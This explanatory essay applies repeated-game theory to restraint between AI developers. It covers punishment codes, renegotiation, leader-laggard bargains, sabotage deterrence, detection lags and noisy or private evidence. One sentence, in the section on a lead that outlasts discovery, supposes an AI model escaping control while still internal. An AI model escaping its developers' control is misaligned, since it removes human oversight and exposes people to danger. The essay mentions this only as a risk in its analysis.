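In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) and *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988), the economist Dilip Abreu showed that players can sustain any subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome by threatening whoever breaches with the equilibrium that is worst for that player. An optimal penal code is a set of these worst punishments. The same punishment serves for every breach, large or small, so players need only one plan for normal play and one punishment plan for each player. Anyone who refuses to go along with a punishment triggers their own punishment.

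In Abreu's 1986 study of firms that choose how much to produce, an optimal punishment that treats all firms alike can be short and severe. The firms flood the market for one period and then return to restricting output. Each firm accepts its losses because refusing would restart the punishment and delay the return to high profits.

In the running example, an optimal penal code leaves the critical discount factor at 0.5, because permanent racing is already the harshest believable punishment. A punishment that hurts everyone also does not answer the renegotiation objection. But a code can treat the two sides differently. After B breaches, B could hold back for one period while A races, and then both could return to restraint.

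| Response to B's breach | A's payoffs afterwards | B's payoffs afterwards | Does A gain by forgiving at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, … | Yes |
| Both race for two periods | 1, 1, 3, … | 1, 1, 3, … | Yes |
| B holds back while A races for one period | 5, 3, 3, … | 0, 3, 3, … | No |

At a discount factor of 0.9, B loses 2.7 in present value from this concession, more than the 2 it gained from the breach. B will also make the concession, because if it raced instead, it would gain 1 now but have to concede next period, again losing 2.7 in present value.

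A one-period concession deters a breach if the discount factor is at least 0.67, and a two-period concession works from about 0.58. Van Damme (1989) showed in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* that cooperation requires no more patience when players can renegotiate than when they can't. Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledge this result in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, although Farrell had at first conjectured that renegotiation would rule out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The minimum discount factor in the running example is therefore still 0.5, although the concessions have to follow a more complicated pattern near that value.

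Renegotiation restricts cooperation more in other games. Farrell and Maskin find that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least nearly a third of it. A firm with a smaller share would have too little to lose, because any punishment must also be good for its rival. But *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that in almost all two-player games with finitely many choices, sufficiently patient players have some efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repairs it under slightly more demanding conditions. The one-period concession above does not depend on that proof, since the payoffs can be checked directly.

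For AI developers, letting the injured party race could be dangerous. A safer concession would be for the company that broke restraint to pause while its rival continued at the safe pace and moved ahead. But the rival's lead might last, so the company could lose far more than one period's profit and might refuse. Without an agreement, both companies would also have to understand which of them should pause and for how long. The lack of a channel for negotiation strengthens the threat of racing by making forgiveness harder to arrange, but it also makes these concessions harder to arrange.

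### When one developer is far behind

A developer that is far behind may have no effective threat against the leader. If A is so far ahead that it would earn 2.9 per period even in an open race, it loses almost nothing when restraint ends. If the other payoffs in the running example stay the same, A's critical discount factor rises to 0.95.

Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stay out of the race. In their model, research by either state may produce discoveries but may also cause accidents that harm both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain they propose, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to what they would do without it, which is usually to race.

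The leader could offer money instead of sharing discoveries, but its lead would grow with every discovery. Suppose the laggard would give up racing for good once it fell ten discoveries behind. The leader could then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume racing when the gap reached nine, while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying at eight, and by the same reasoning the deal would never start. Sharing discoveries avoids this problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always return to the race.

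Payments do not always unravel, because when discoveries are rare, the laggard can expect to be paid for a long time even if the gap is one step from the point where payments end. Stafford and Trager find that in some cases only payments work. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far away.

The size of the gap also determines whether sharing works. If ordinary advances are worth little, sharing works when the gap is large, because a laggard that far behind gains little from racing. If they are worth more, the laggard would race however far behind it was, and sharing may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery per period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. Sharing works when the leader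 is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing.

If the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in this example, the bargain becomes impossible whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard is more willing to stay out, but the leader is no longer worried enough about losing to share. A laggard that is far behind can still have some leverage if its accidents would harm the leader, because the leader then has a reason to keep it from doing research even when it is unlikely to win.

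Stafford and Trager based their bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge evidence that states receiving such help were more likely to seek weapons. Their bargain also restrains only the laggard, which leaves the race. The leader keeps doing research, with no requirement to slow down, and can still cause accidents.

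### Punishments other than racing

A developer or government could also respond to a breach without speeding up its own AI work. The options differ in cost, speed and the risk of escalation:

| Punishment | Cost to the punisher | Speed | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming racing | Possibly very high, if racing adds danger | Quick to start, slower to close a gap | A race that is hard to stop |
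| Ending access or cooperation | Lost sales, or lost help from the rival | Often immediate | Usually low |
| Export controls | Lost sales, and a rival that builds its own supply | Slow, because delivered chips keep working | Moderate, through trade retaliation |
| Sabotaging data centres | Small if it stays secret, very large if it leads to war | Fast if prepared in advance | Highest |

A could also punish B by ending access or cooperation, for example by refusing to sell B computing services or to share safety research. Suppose B loses 2.5 and A loses 0.5 if A does this for one period. At a discount factor of 0.9, B's loss has a present value of 2.25, enough to deter a breach that would gain B 2. But both would be better off if A forgave B, so the renegotiation objection applies again. A has a stronger reason to carry out the punishment if it profits from doing so, for example by winning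 B's customers.

Only governments can impose export controls. They deter a breach only if the target has something left to lose and expects to keep it by holding back. A ban already in force for other reasons can't punish a new breach, although a government could tighten it or offer to lift it in return for restraint.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence through sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would disrupt the project with cyberattacks on training runs or, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. This threat could work even for a state too far behind to race, and carrying it out would not require building a dangerous system.

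One objection is that states may not know when to sabotage a rival's project. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when it may be hard to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary research. An attack based on a mistaken suspicion could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Sabotage may also achieve little, since a developer can spread its computing across many sites and keep copies of its models. Destroying a data centre might delay the project by only a few months and encourage the developer to hide the next one.

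A state threatened with sabotage may also doubt that its rival would carry out the threat, because attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that states could begin with limited, covert attacks, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities. Threats of limited attacks are more believable, but a determined developer could withstand such attacks more easily.

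## How quickly must a breach be noticed?

A believable threat to resume racing deters a breach only if rivals discover the breach before it has paid for itself. The time they take is the detection lag, L. Suppose payoffs arrive continuously at the yearly rates of the running example. A developer that breaks restraint earns T = 5 a year until its rival finds out and P = 1 a year afterwards, while continued restraint would earn it R = 3 a year. Let r be the rate at which later payoffs lose value, including the risk that the contest ends. The breach is then worth

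[T(1 − exp(−rL)) + P exp(−rL)]/r.

Restraint is worth R/r, so it is worthwhile if

L ≤ ln((T − P)/(T − R))/r.

The critical discount factor also limits how long a breach can go unnoticed, because the lag before detection is the length of a period. In the running example, restraint can last only if payoffs keep at least half their value over that lag.

| Payoffs | Longest lag at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 2 |
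|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 6.9 years | 1.4 years | 4 months |
| T = 9, the rest unchanged | 2.9 years | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| P = −5 and S = −6, the rest unchanged | 16 years | 3.2 years | 10 months |

A rate of 2 suits a developer that expects the contest to last about six months. At a rate of 0.1, a rival would have to cheat for years before the breach paid off.

The average lag can be somewhat longer if the time of discovery is random. If discovery is equally likely at every moment of a breach, restraint works in the running example with an average lag of up to 1/r, which is 10 years at r = 0.1. The extra profits from a late discovery lie further in the future, so they are worth less to the cheat than the profits it loses from an early one.

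### When rivals learn at different times

With more than two developers, some may notice a breach before others. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) proves that the folk theorem still holds when each player observes every other player after some fixed delay, but less patient players may lose some equilibria. In its three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector earns 4, and each of two defectors earns 2.

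If all players see each other's choices immediately, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least one third. Suppose instead that players 1 and 3 see each other's choices one period late, but there is no delay between player 2 and either of them. If player 1 defects, player 2 responds in the next period and player 3 one period later. Player 1 therefore earns 2 for one period before its payoff falls to 1, which raises the critical discount factor to about 0.41. However long the delay between players 1 and 3, the critical factor never exceeds one half. A single well-informed rival can therefore provide much of the deterrence, if its response alone lowers the defector's payoff enough.

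Delays cause a further problem when players do not know what the others have already learned. If A discovers that B has broken restraint and immediately starts racing, C may not have heard about B yet and may think A cheated first. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014), in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags*, avoid this confusion by having players wait to respond until everyone is likely to have the news.

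Suppose developers choose their pace every month and news takes at most two months to reach everyone. The developers divide the months into three separate threads. January, April and July belong to the first, February, May and August to the second, and March, June and September to the third. Each month, developers respond only to what happened in earlier months of the same thread. A developer that learns in February of a January breach therefore waits until April to respond, and by then everyone knows the reason for the response.

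Each thread is an ordinary repeated game without delays, except that three months pass between rounds. If the monthly discount factor is δ, the discount factor in each thread is δ³. Restraint in the running example therefore requires δ³ to be at least 0.5, or δ to be at least about 0.79. The lag formula gives the same answer, because a cheat earns T for three months before anyone responds. Fudenberg and colleagues use this method to show that if every sufficiently patient group can achieve certain payoffs in equilibrium without delays, those payoffs are also achievable with delays of limited length, provided the group is patient enough.

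They also allow delays of any length, and even news that never arrives. For two players, the folk theorem still holds if news is unlikely to be lost for good and, when it arrives, shows each other's choices almost perfectly. For larger groups that see noisy public signals, it holds under further conditions, including that players can message each other immediately and that a player who has missed some news thinks it unlikely that everyone else has missed it too. Both results assume that players know which period each piece of news concerns. Evidence that a rival trained a powerful model at some unknown time would not meet this assumption.

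*Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) extends the method to games with several states, where the situation may change while players wait for news. The threads therefore need more careful scheduling.

Delay can even help when the evidence is noisy. *Reputation and Information Lag* (Obara and Bhaskar, 2019) studies a firm that can secretly cut its effort. Bad products are more likely after low effort but sometimes appear after high effort too, so punishing the firm for a bad product can hurt it when it was only unlucky. If information arrives late, one threat of punishment can encourage effort over several periods. Suppose high effort without punishment would give the firm a payoff of 1, cutting effort would add 0.5, and the chance of a bad product is 10% with high effort and 40% with low effort. For a very patient firm, the paper's formula gives a best equilibrium payoff of about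 0.83 without delay and 0.92 with a delay of one period.

Obara and Bhaskar note that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce had found a similar benefit in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where signals arrive in batches. But an AI developer may use the delay to get ahead.

### A lead that outlasts the discovery

The lag formula assumes that a cheat's yearly payoff falls to P as soon as its rival responds, as if the two were level again. If each year of undetected racing instead permanently adds 1 to the cheat's yearly payoff in the race that follows, then after a lag of L years it earns 1 + L per year rather than 1.

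| Discount rate r | Longest lag if the lead disappears | Longest lag if the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 11 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 4 months |

The delay in noticing a breach that restraint can survive shrinks most for the most patient developers, because they give the most weight to the years when the lead is profitable. However patient the developers are, restraint cannot survive a two-year delay, because a cheat with a two-year lead would earn as much per year as under restraint.

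Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag to their September model, in which firms pace along a rising safety threshold. Each firm deploys a model a fixed time L after building it. Until then the model earns nothing, adds no danger and is invisible to the rival. If both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race, its rival finds out only when the first of the faster-built models is deployed, and then races too. By then the first firm to race has a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed at which safety advances. The rival cannot close the gap because both firms are now developing at top speed.

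As before, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. For a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the value of the breach simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − exp(−aL))/a + exp(−aL)/b,

where a = r + λ − α + gβ and b = r + λ − α + β. The first term is the profit earned while the rival's deployed models still date from its pacing period, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. Both count from the moment when the breach first affects profits. With no lag, B equals 1/b, the value of joint racing. As the lag grows, B rises towards 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never finds out.

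Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). The longest tolerable lag, L\*, is the one at which B equals this value. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, pacing is worth 0.40, and the formula gives these results by arithmetic:

| Hazard λ | Breach noticed at once | Breach never noticed | Longest tolerable lag L\* | Lead gained over that lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
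| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The lags are in the model's units of time, which don't correspond to a fixed number of months. At a hazard of 0.75, a firm that cheated undetected for the longest tolerable lag would earn 14% more in the race that followed than if the firms had been level, and its rival would earn 23% less.

Proposition 4 of the paper distinguishes three cases, using the same cutoffs as the model without a lag:

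- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
- If the effective hazard is at least that high and the actual hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain pacing if and only if the lag is at most L\*.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

In the example, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 1, even a firm that could race forever undetected would gain nothing, because the extra danger would cancel the extra profit. In the middle case, both firms pace until they see or commit a breach, then race. This punishment is believable whatever hidden progress the rival has made, for the same reason as in the model without a lag.

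Joint racing remains possible at every lag and every hazard, although the proposition concerns Nash equilibria, not the stricter subgame-perfect kind.

With a lag, patience matters even under a constant hazard. The gain from a breach comes before the punishment, so a firm that discounts the future heavily has more reason to cheat. At a hazard of 0.75, L\* falls from 0.63 at r = 1.5 to 0.27 at r = 3 and 0.07 at r = 10.

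Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an independent evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could report this progress. In the example, an evaluator who cut the lag from 0.5 to 0.2 would make pacing possible at a hazard of 0.75, but not at 0.55, where the lag must be 0.04 or less. At a hazard of 0.25, even immediate disclosure would not make pacing possible.

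The tolerable lag would be shorter if hidden AI models sped up research, because the cheating developer's lead would then grow faster. The game-theoretic model also assumes that danger begins only at deployment. If an AI model could escape control while still internal, racing in secret would put the cheating developer at risk before it earned anything, which would make cheating less attractive.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

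Rivals may also be slow to learn that a developer has stopped. In their July model, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that this news arrives at random at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. When the news arrives, a firm learns for certain that its rival has stopped, but not when. Until then, it can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

A firm that stops first pays for the delay. Its technology stands still while its rival's progress reduces its profit, and the danger continues until the rival hears the news and stops too. In one example, profits follow the same formula as in the September model, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and a constant hazard λ = 1. The danger already outweighs the gain from further progress, so with immediate news both firms would stop at once. Per unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

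- 10 if both firms stop together
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if one stops and the other never does

Stopping first is better than racing forever if ω exceeds rα/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15 here. Below that rate, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain, and another in which both firms stop together. The threshold is low because stopping together is worth much more than racing. At ω = 1/15, stopping first is as good as racing forever, even though the news has only a 6% chance of arriving before a disaster.

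Above the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would prefer the other to stop first. The firm that stops second gains some extra technology before the news arrives. Faster news shrinks this advantage, while each moment of joint delay does both firms as much harm as before, so they have less reason to delay. Under further conditions on profits and danger, Fudenberg and Koh show that the frontier's expected overshoot beyond the ceiling that applies when news is immediate is at most of order 1/ω. In this example, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.18 when ω is 100 and 0.08 when ω is 200.

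### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival will stop once it hears the news. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", though a developer that saw no danger in AI might behave the same way. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, which is the chance that it is rational divided by the chance that it is not.

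Rational firms can now stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop at the same expected time without waiting for news. Either way, a firm that stops loses 0.44 compared with racing forever (1.18 − 0.74) if its rival never stops.

Faster news of a rival's actions makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it can also make a joint stop harder to achieve. A firm that expects its rival to stop now could keep racing until it has proof. If the rival does stop, the firm that waited loses some of the benefit of an immediate joint stop. Faster news reduces this loss, from 5.6 at ω = 0.3 to 1.9 at ω = 2. When the loss is small enough, both firms prefer to wait, and neither stops.

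| Rate of news ω | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Outcome at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.35 | Both may stop together, or race forever |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Both race forever in every equilibrium |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.086 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

At odds of 0.09, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together then no longer works once ω passes about 0.43, and stopping first begins to work at about 1.79. Between these rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster, so a modest improvement in transparency could make matters worse, even though a large one would help.

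This gap disappears with more trust. At odds of 0.5, or a one-in-three chance that the rival is rational, stopping together works at all three rates in the table. When ω is 2, stopping first is also worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 3%. Neither trust nor transparency can fully replace the other. Stopping first requires odds of about 0.05 even if news is immediate, and it is never worthwhile when ω is below 1/15, whatever the odds.

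To stop together, both firms must also expect the same stopping time, which may be difficult without an agreement. Stopping first would require less trust if firms could restart, because a firm whose rival didn't stop could rejoin the race instead of falling behind for good.

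## What if the evidence about a rival is noisy, or each side sees different evidence?

Suppose that A and B are both holding back when B's newest model scores far above the trend on a public benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A cannot tell from the score alone whether B secretly trained a larger model, which would be a breach, or found a more efficient way to train one of the permitted size.

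In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, news of a rival's progress may be late but is never wrong, so no firm punishes an innocent rival. If real companies treated every jump in a rival's progress as a breach of restraint, the first discovery that made development more efficient would start a race.

In game theory, monitoring is public when all players see the same signals of past conduct and private when each sees its own. A published benchmark score is a public signal. If A's engineers try to work out how B achieved that score, their findings are a private signal.

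### The cost of false alarms

Let p be the probability of a jump in a period when both companies hold back, and q the probability when one of them races. A false alarm therefore has probability p, and q is the chance of detecting a breach. Assume that the companies have no other evidence about each other, and that under the grim trigger both race forever after the first jump by either. Until then, each expects an average payoff per period of

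v = (1 − δ)R + δ[(1 − p)v + pP].

The first term is the current period's payoff, and the second covers the future, in which restraint continues with probability 1 − p. Solving for v gives

v = P + (1 − δ)(R − P)/(1 − δ + δp).

A breach gains T − R now but raises the probability of a permanent race from p to q. Restraint is worthwhile if

δ(q − p)(v − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

In the running example, R − P and T − R are both 2, so the condition simplifies to

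δ(1 + q − 2p) ≥ 1.

With perfect evidence (p = 0 and q = 1), this gives the usual critical discount factor of 0.5. The false-alarm probability counts twice because false alarms make a breach harder to distinguish from bad luck and also shorten the period of restraint that a developer would risk by cheating.

| False alarms p | Detection q | Critical discount factor | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
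| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.38 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.91 | Restraint fails |

In the second row, an innocent jump ends restraint after 20 periods on average. The third row shows what might happen if the companies also reacted to smaller jumps. They would catch more breaches but also punish more discoveries, and restraint would be worth less to both. In the last row, δ(1 + q − 2p) is 0.99, so restraint narrowly fails.

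Patience does not solve this problem under the grim trigger. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the second row lowers the average payoff to 1.34, because patient companies give more weight to the endless race that a false alarm will eventually start.

A temporary punishment works better. With the same evidence and δ = 0.9, four periods of racing after each jump are enough to deter a breach, and the average payoff rises to 2.73. Even if the companies could adjust the length of the punishment exactly, the best they could do by punishing both sides equally would be

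R − p(T − R)/(q − p),

or about 2.78. This limit doesn't depend on δ, so more patience cannot raise it. It exceeds the payoff from joint racing only if q is more than twice p. Better evidence does raise the limit. If B published its new training method and A could reproduce the jump, p might fall to 0.01, and the limit would then be 2.96. But B would be giving its discovery away.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

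*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger price, then compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, so when the price falls below the trigger, they all understand that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each firm would gain by secretly producing more and letting the others blame demand. Once a price war begins, each firm does best by competing, given that the others are competing.

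The same reasoning applies to the benchmark. If the threat works, neither company breaches, so every jump comes from an honest discovery. A may still have to respond even when it is almost certain that B is innocent, because if A excused jumps whenever it believed B was innocent, B could race and call the result a discovery.

Green and Porter add that firms may do better to restrict output less than a monopolist would. Each then has less to gain from cheating, so shorter or rarer price wars are enough to deter it. AI companies could likewise choose a pace somewhat faster than their ideal to make races rarer or shorter.

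In one illustration, each week of normal conduct has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week price war, so a price war occurs about once a year even though the cartel is stable. An outsider who saw AI companies race for a few months and then slow down again therefore couldn't conclude that their restraint had failed.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to AI. Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms can predict one another's incentives well. They also assume that the firms set up their scheme by explicit agreement. In a footnote they allow that it could arise tacitly, but think this less natural because the scheme is complex and needs close coordination. AI rivals would have the same difficulty, because they would need a shared view of how large a jump starts a race and when the race ends, and they might never reach one without talking.

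### Evidence that identifies the cheat

Joint punishments hurt both companies, and bad luck alone can trigger them. If the evidence points to one company, that company can make a concession instead, and part of what it loses goes to its rival.

Suppose a benchmark shows which company's model jumped. Each company has a 2.5% chance of a jump in a period when it holds back and a 47.5% chance when it races, so the combined chance is still 5% when both hold back and 50% when one races. After a jump, the company responsible holds back for two periods while its rival races, and the two periods restart if it jumps again. At δ = 0.9, neither company gains by breaking mutual restraint or by refusing to hold back after its own jump. Each has an average payoff of about 2.96, compared with 2.73 when both respond to a jump by racing for four periods.

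Levine and colleagues proved a folk theorem for noisy public signals. Its central condition is that, for some combination of choices, no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public signals as a deviation by another. If the signals also distinguish each player's own choices from one another, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs. *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005), a blog post based on a survey by the economist David Pearce, calls these conditions pairwise full rank and individual full rank. An *Erratum* later replaced the faulty proof of one step in the theorem's derivation, but the step holds as first stated.

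Signs of faster progress in the field as a whole do not meet this condition. Requiring B to make a concession to A after every such sign would deter B from racing but reward A for racing. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) found the same problem in a partnership where a joint project succeeds or fails depending on the partners' total effort. Even very patient partners could not come close to the best outcome.

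This finding implies that a company trying to support restraint should publish results under its own name, with enough detail to distinguish its progress from that of other developers. Two noisy measures, each tracking one developer, can be more useful than a single accurate measure of the whole industry.

### When deciding more often makes restraint harder

Quicker responses help sustain restraint when the evidence is clear, but they can harm it when the evidence is noisy. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that the effect depends on whether the signals are bad news or good news. Bad news, such as a benchmark jump, is more likely after a breach, while good news is more likely after restraint.

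In a good-news example, inspectors publish an average of four favourable reports a year if both companies hold back and two if one races. If the companies reconsider their pace once a year, a year without any report is strong evidence of racing, because it has a 2% chance under restraint and a 14% chance after a breach. If they reconsider every month, a month without a report has a 72% chance under restraint and an 85% chance after a breach. A company that treated every month without a report as a sign of racing would therefore be wrong in most months when both were holding back.

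Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, proved that two firms cannot collude in the limit as their reaction time approaches zero, if their information is noisy, arrives continuously without sudden events, and depends only on their total output. For AI developers, such a signal might be an index of the whole field's progress that rises a little faster when one of them races.

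The table compares the three kinds of evidence in the running example for a yearly discount factor of 0.95. The yearly chance of a jump is 5% under restraint and 50% after a breach, and the inspectors report as described above. A year-long breach raises the index's average for that year by two standard deviations. Each entry is the highest average payoff restraint can give if both companies are punished together after a jump, after a period without a report, or when the index passes a chosen level.

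| Companies reconsider their pace | Benchmark jumps | Favourable reports | Gradual index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Every quarter | 2.8 | Restraint fails | 2.9 |
| Every month | 2.8 | Restraint fails | 2.6 |
| Every week | 2.8 | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

The gradual index is the best evidence when the companies decide once a year, but it is useless when they decide every week. A week of racing moves the weekly average by only 0.28 standard deviations, so a test strict enough to deter a breach sets off too many false alarms. In general, if the companies decide four times as often, the gain from a breach lasting one period falls to about a quarter, but the false alarms that come with deterring it fall only to about half.

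Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why judging the index only once a year fails if the companies watch it every week and can change pace in between. After some months of slow progress in the field, a developer could race for a while with little risk that the yearly average would look suspicious. After some months of fast progress, it would want to slow down to avoid a punishment, but would rather its rival slowed down instead. Each developer expects the other to do some of this slowing down later, so each races more from the start.

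Concessions and payments between the firms don't help, because the index doesn't show which firm cheated. Even if the evidence distinguishes the firms slightly, Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that collusion remains very limited when the signals about the two firms are highly correlated, as benchmark scores might be when both developers use the same published research.

The lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal-feed additive, first tried to hold a target price, but when the price fell, its members could not tell who was overproducing. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, they then had a trade association collect each company's output every month. A company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The members could use the monthly figures to identify a cheat, and they had a longer record to judge.

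AI companies could copy both changes by reporting individually and at fixed intervals. But if they could change pace much between reports, the yearly-review problem would return. Large training runs may help if companies cannot easily expand them once they have started. A sudden benchmark jump is also easier to use as evidence than a slow drift, although an innocent company will sometimes produce a jump.

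### When each company sees different evidence

So far, A and B have agreed about what happened, even when they didn't know why. Now suppose each investigates the other's results privately. A's engineers try to reproduce B's latest score with a model of the permitted size and report a suspicious result if they fail. They fail 5% of the time if B held back and 50% of the time if B raced. B investigates A in the same way, and neither learns what the other concluded.

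The grim trigger no longer works at δ = 0.9, although the same probabilities would sustain it if the results were public. Consider the first period:

1. Under the grim trigger, B holds back in the first period. A knows this, so if its engineers report a suspicious result, A concludes that it is a false alarm.
2. B doesn't know about A's result. There is a 95% chance that B's own investigation found nothing, in which case B will hold back again.
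3. If A now races forever, its expected discounted payoffs add up to 16.9. If it ignores the result and returns to the original plan, they add up to 21.2.
4. A therefore ignores the suspicious result. B can foresee this, so it can race in the first period without being punished for it.

With a public signal, A would have carried out the threat, because B would have seen the same jump and started racing too. Private evidence removes this reason to punish, because A's result is evidence only about B's past conduct, which A already knew, and doesn't help A predict what B will do next.

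In later periods, B might have started racing because of its own false alarm, so A has to estimate what B has seen, what B believes A has seen, and so on. These estimates depend on the entire history, which makes equilibria hard to find and would make them even harder for a company to follow.

### Restraint without shared evidence

Mailath and Morris (2002), in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, showed that a public equilibrium survives small differences in what the players see if its incentives are strict, behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent signals, and each player is nearly certain that the others read the evidence as it does. Because old signals drop out, a disagreement about one signal eventually stops affecting behaviour. Under the grim trigger, one developer could keep racing forever over a jump that the other had dismissed.

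For real companies, this suggests relying on the same few benchmarks and letting old suspicions lapse. It helps little if A's engineers often reach different conclusions from B's.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, studied strategies that work whatever each player believes about the other's evidence. Each player randomises so that its rival does equally well whichever choice the rival makes, so the rival doesn't need to guess what that player has seen.

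Here is one such strategy for A, with the probabilities above and δ = 0.9:

- If A has been holding back, it continues after a reassuring result. After a suspicious result, it switches to racing with a probability of 74%.
- If A has been racing, it continues after a suspicious result. After a reassuring result, it returns to restraint with a probability of 37%.

Whether B holds back or races, it can expect an average of 2.78 from that point on if A is about to hold back, and 2.11 if A is about to race. B is therefore willing to use the same strategy, and each company averages 2.78 if both begin by holding back. This is the same average as the best joint punishment achieves with public evidence, even though neither company ever learns what the other has seen.

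The strategy is fragile because B does equally well whether it races or holds back, so a small error about B's payoffs or the quality of A's investigation would make B prefer one or the other. A board would also have to let a random draw decide whether to start a race. The strategy proves that restraint is possible under private evidence, but it is hard to imagine a company using it.

*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) proves that a folk theorem holds for almost all forms of private monitoring, provided that each player can receive enough different signals. The players need no channel for messages because, in the proof, they play in long blocks and use some of their actions as a code to coordinate later behaviour.

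If a developer's actions are its training runs, sending even a short message through them could take years, and the theorem also requires very patient players. The theorem shows that restraint is possible in principle when evidence is private, but it doesn't give developers a workable method, since they could exchange the same information in an afternoon by talking.

### Exchanging reports

Players who see different evidence can make it public by announcing what they have seen. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, independently proved folk theorems for this case. Everyone hears the announcements, so everyone knows when a punishment begins. Both papers also show that announcing evidence less often can help, because judging several periods of evidence together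 leads to fewer harmful mistakes.

Developers must have a reason to report their evidence truthfully. If developer A's report of a suspicious result would start a joint race, A would rather keep quiet. If it would instead force developer B to hold back while A raced, A would gain by accusing B falsely. The usual solution is to make A's payoff independent of what it reports. This is easier with three or more developers, because A's evidence about B can then trigger a concession from B that benefits C. With only two, it is hard to punish B without affecting A.

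Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, show that under some conditions two firms can earn more by exchanging sales reports that nobody can verify than they could in any equilibrium without communication. In their model, each firm sees its own sales but not its rival's price. The firms' sales are closely correlated when both charge the same high price, and less so when one secretly undercuts the other. The firms report their sales at the same time and start a price war if the reports are too far apart. A firm that has cut its price cannot reliably avoid the price war by lying, because it can no longer predict its rival's report well.

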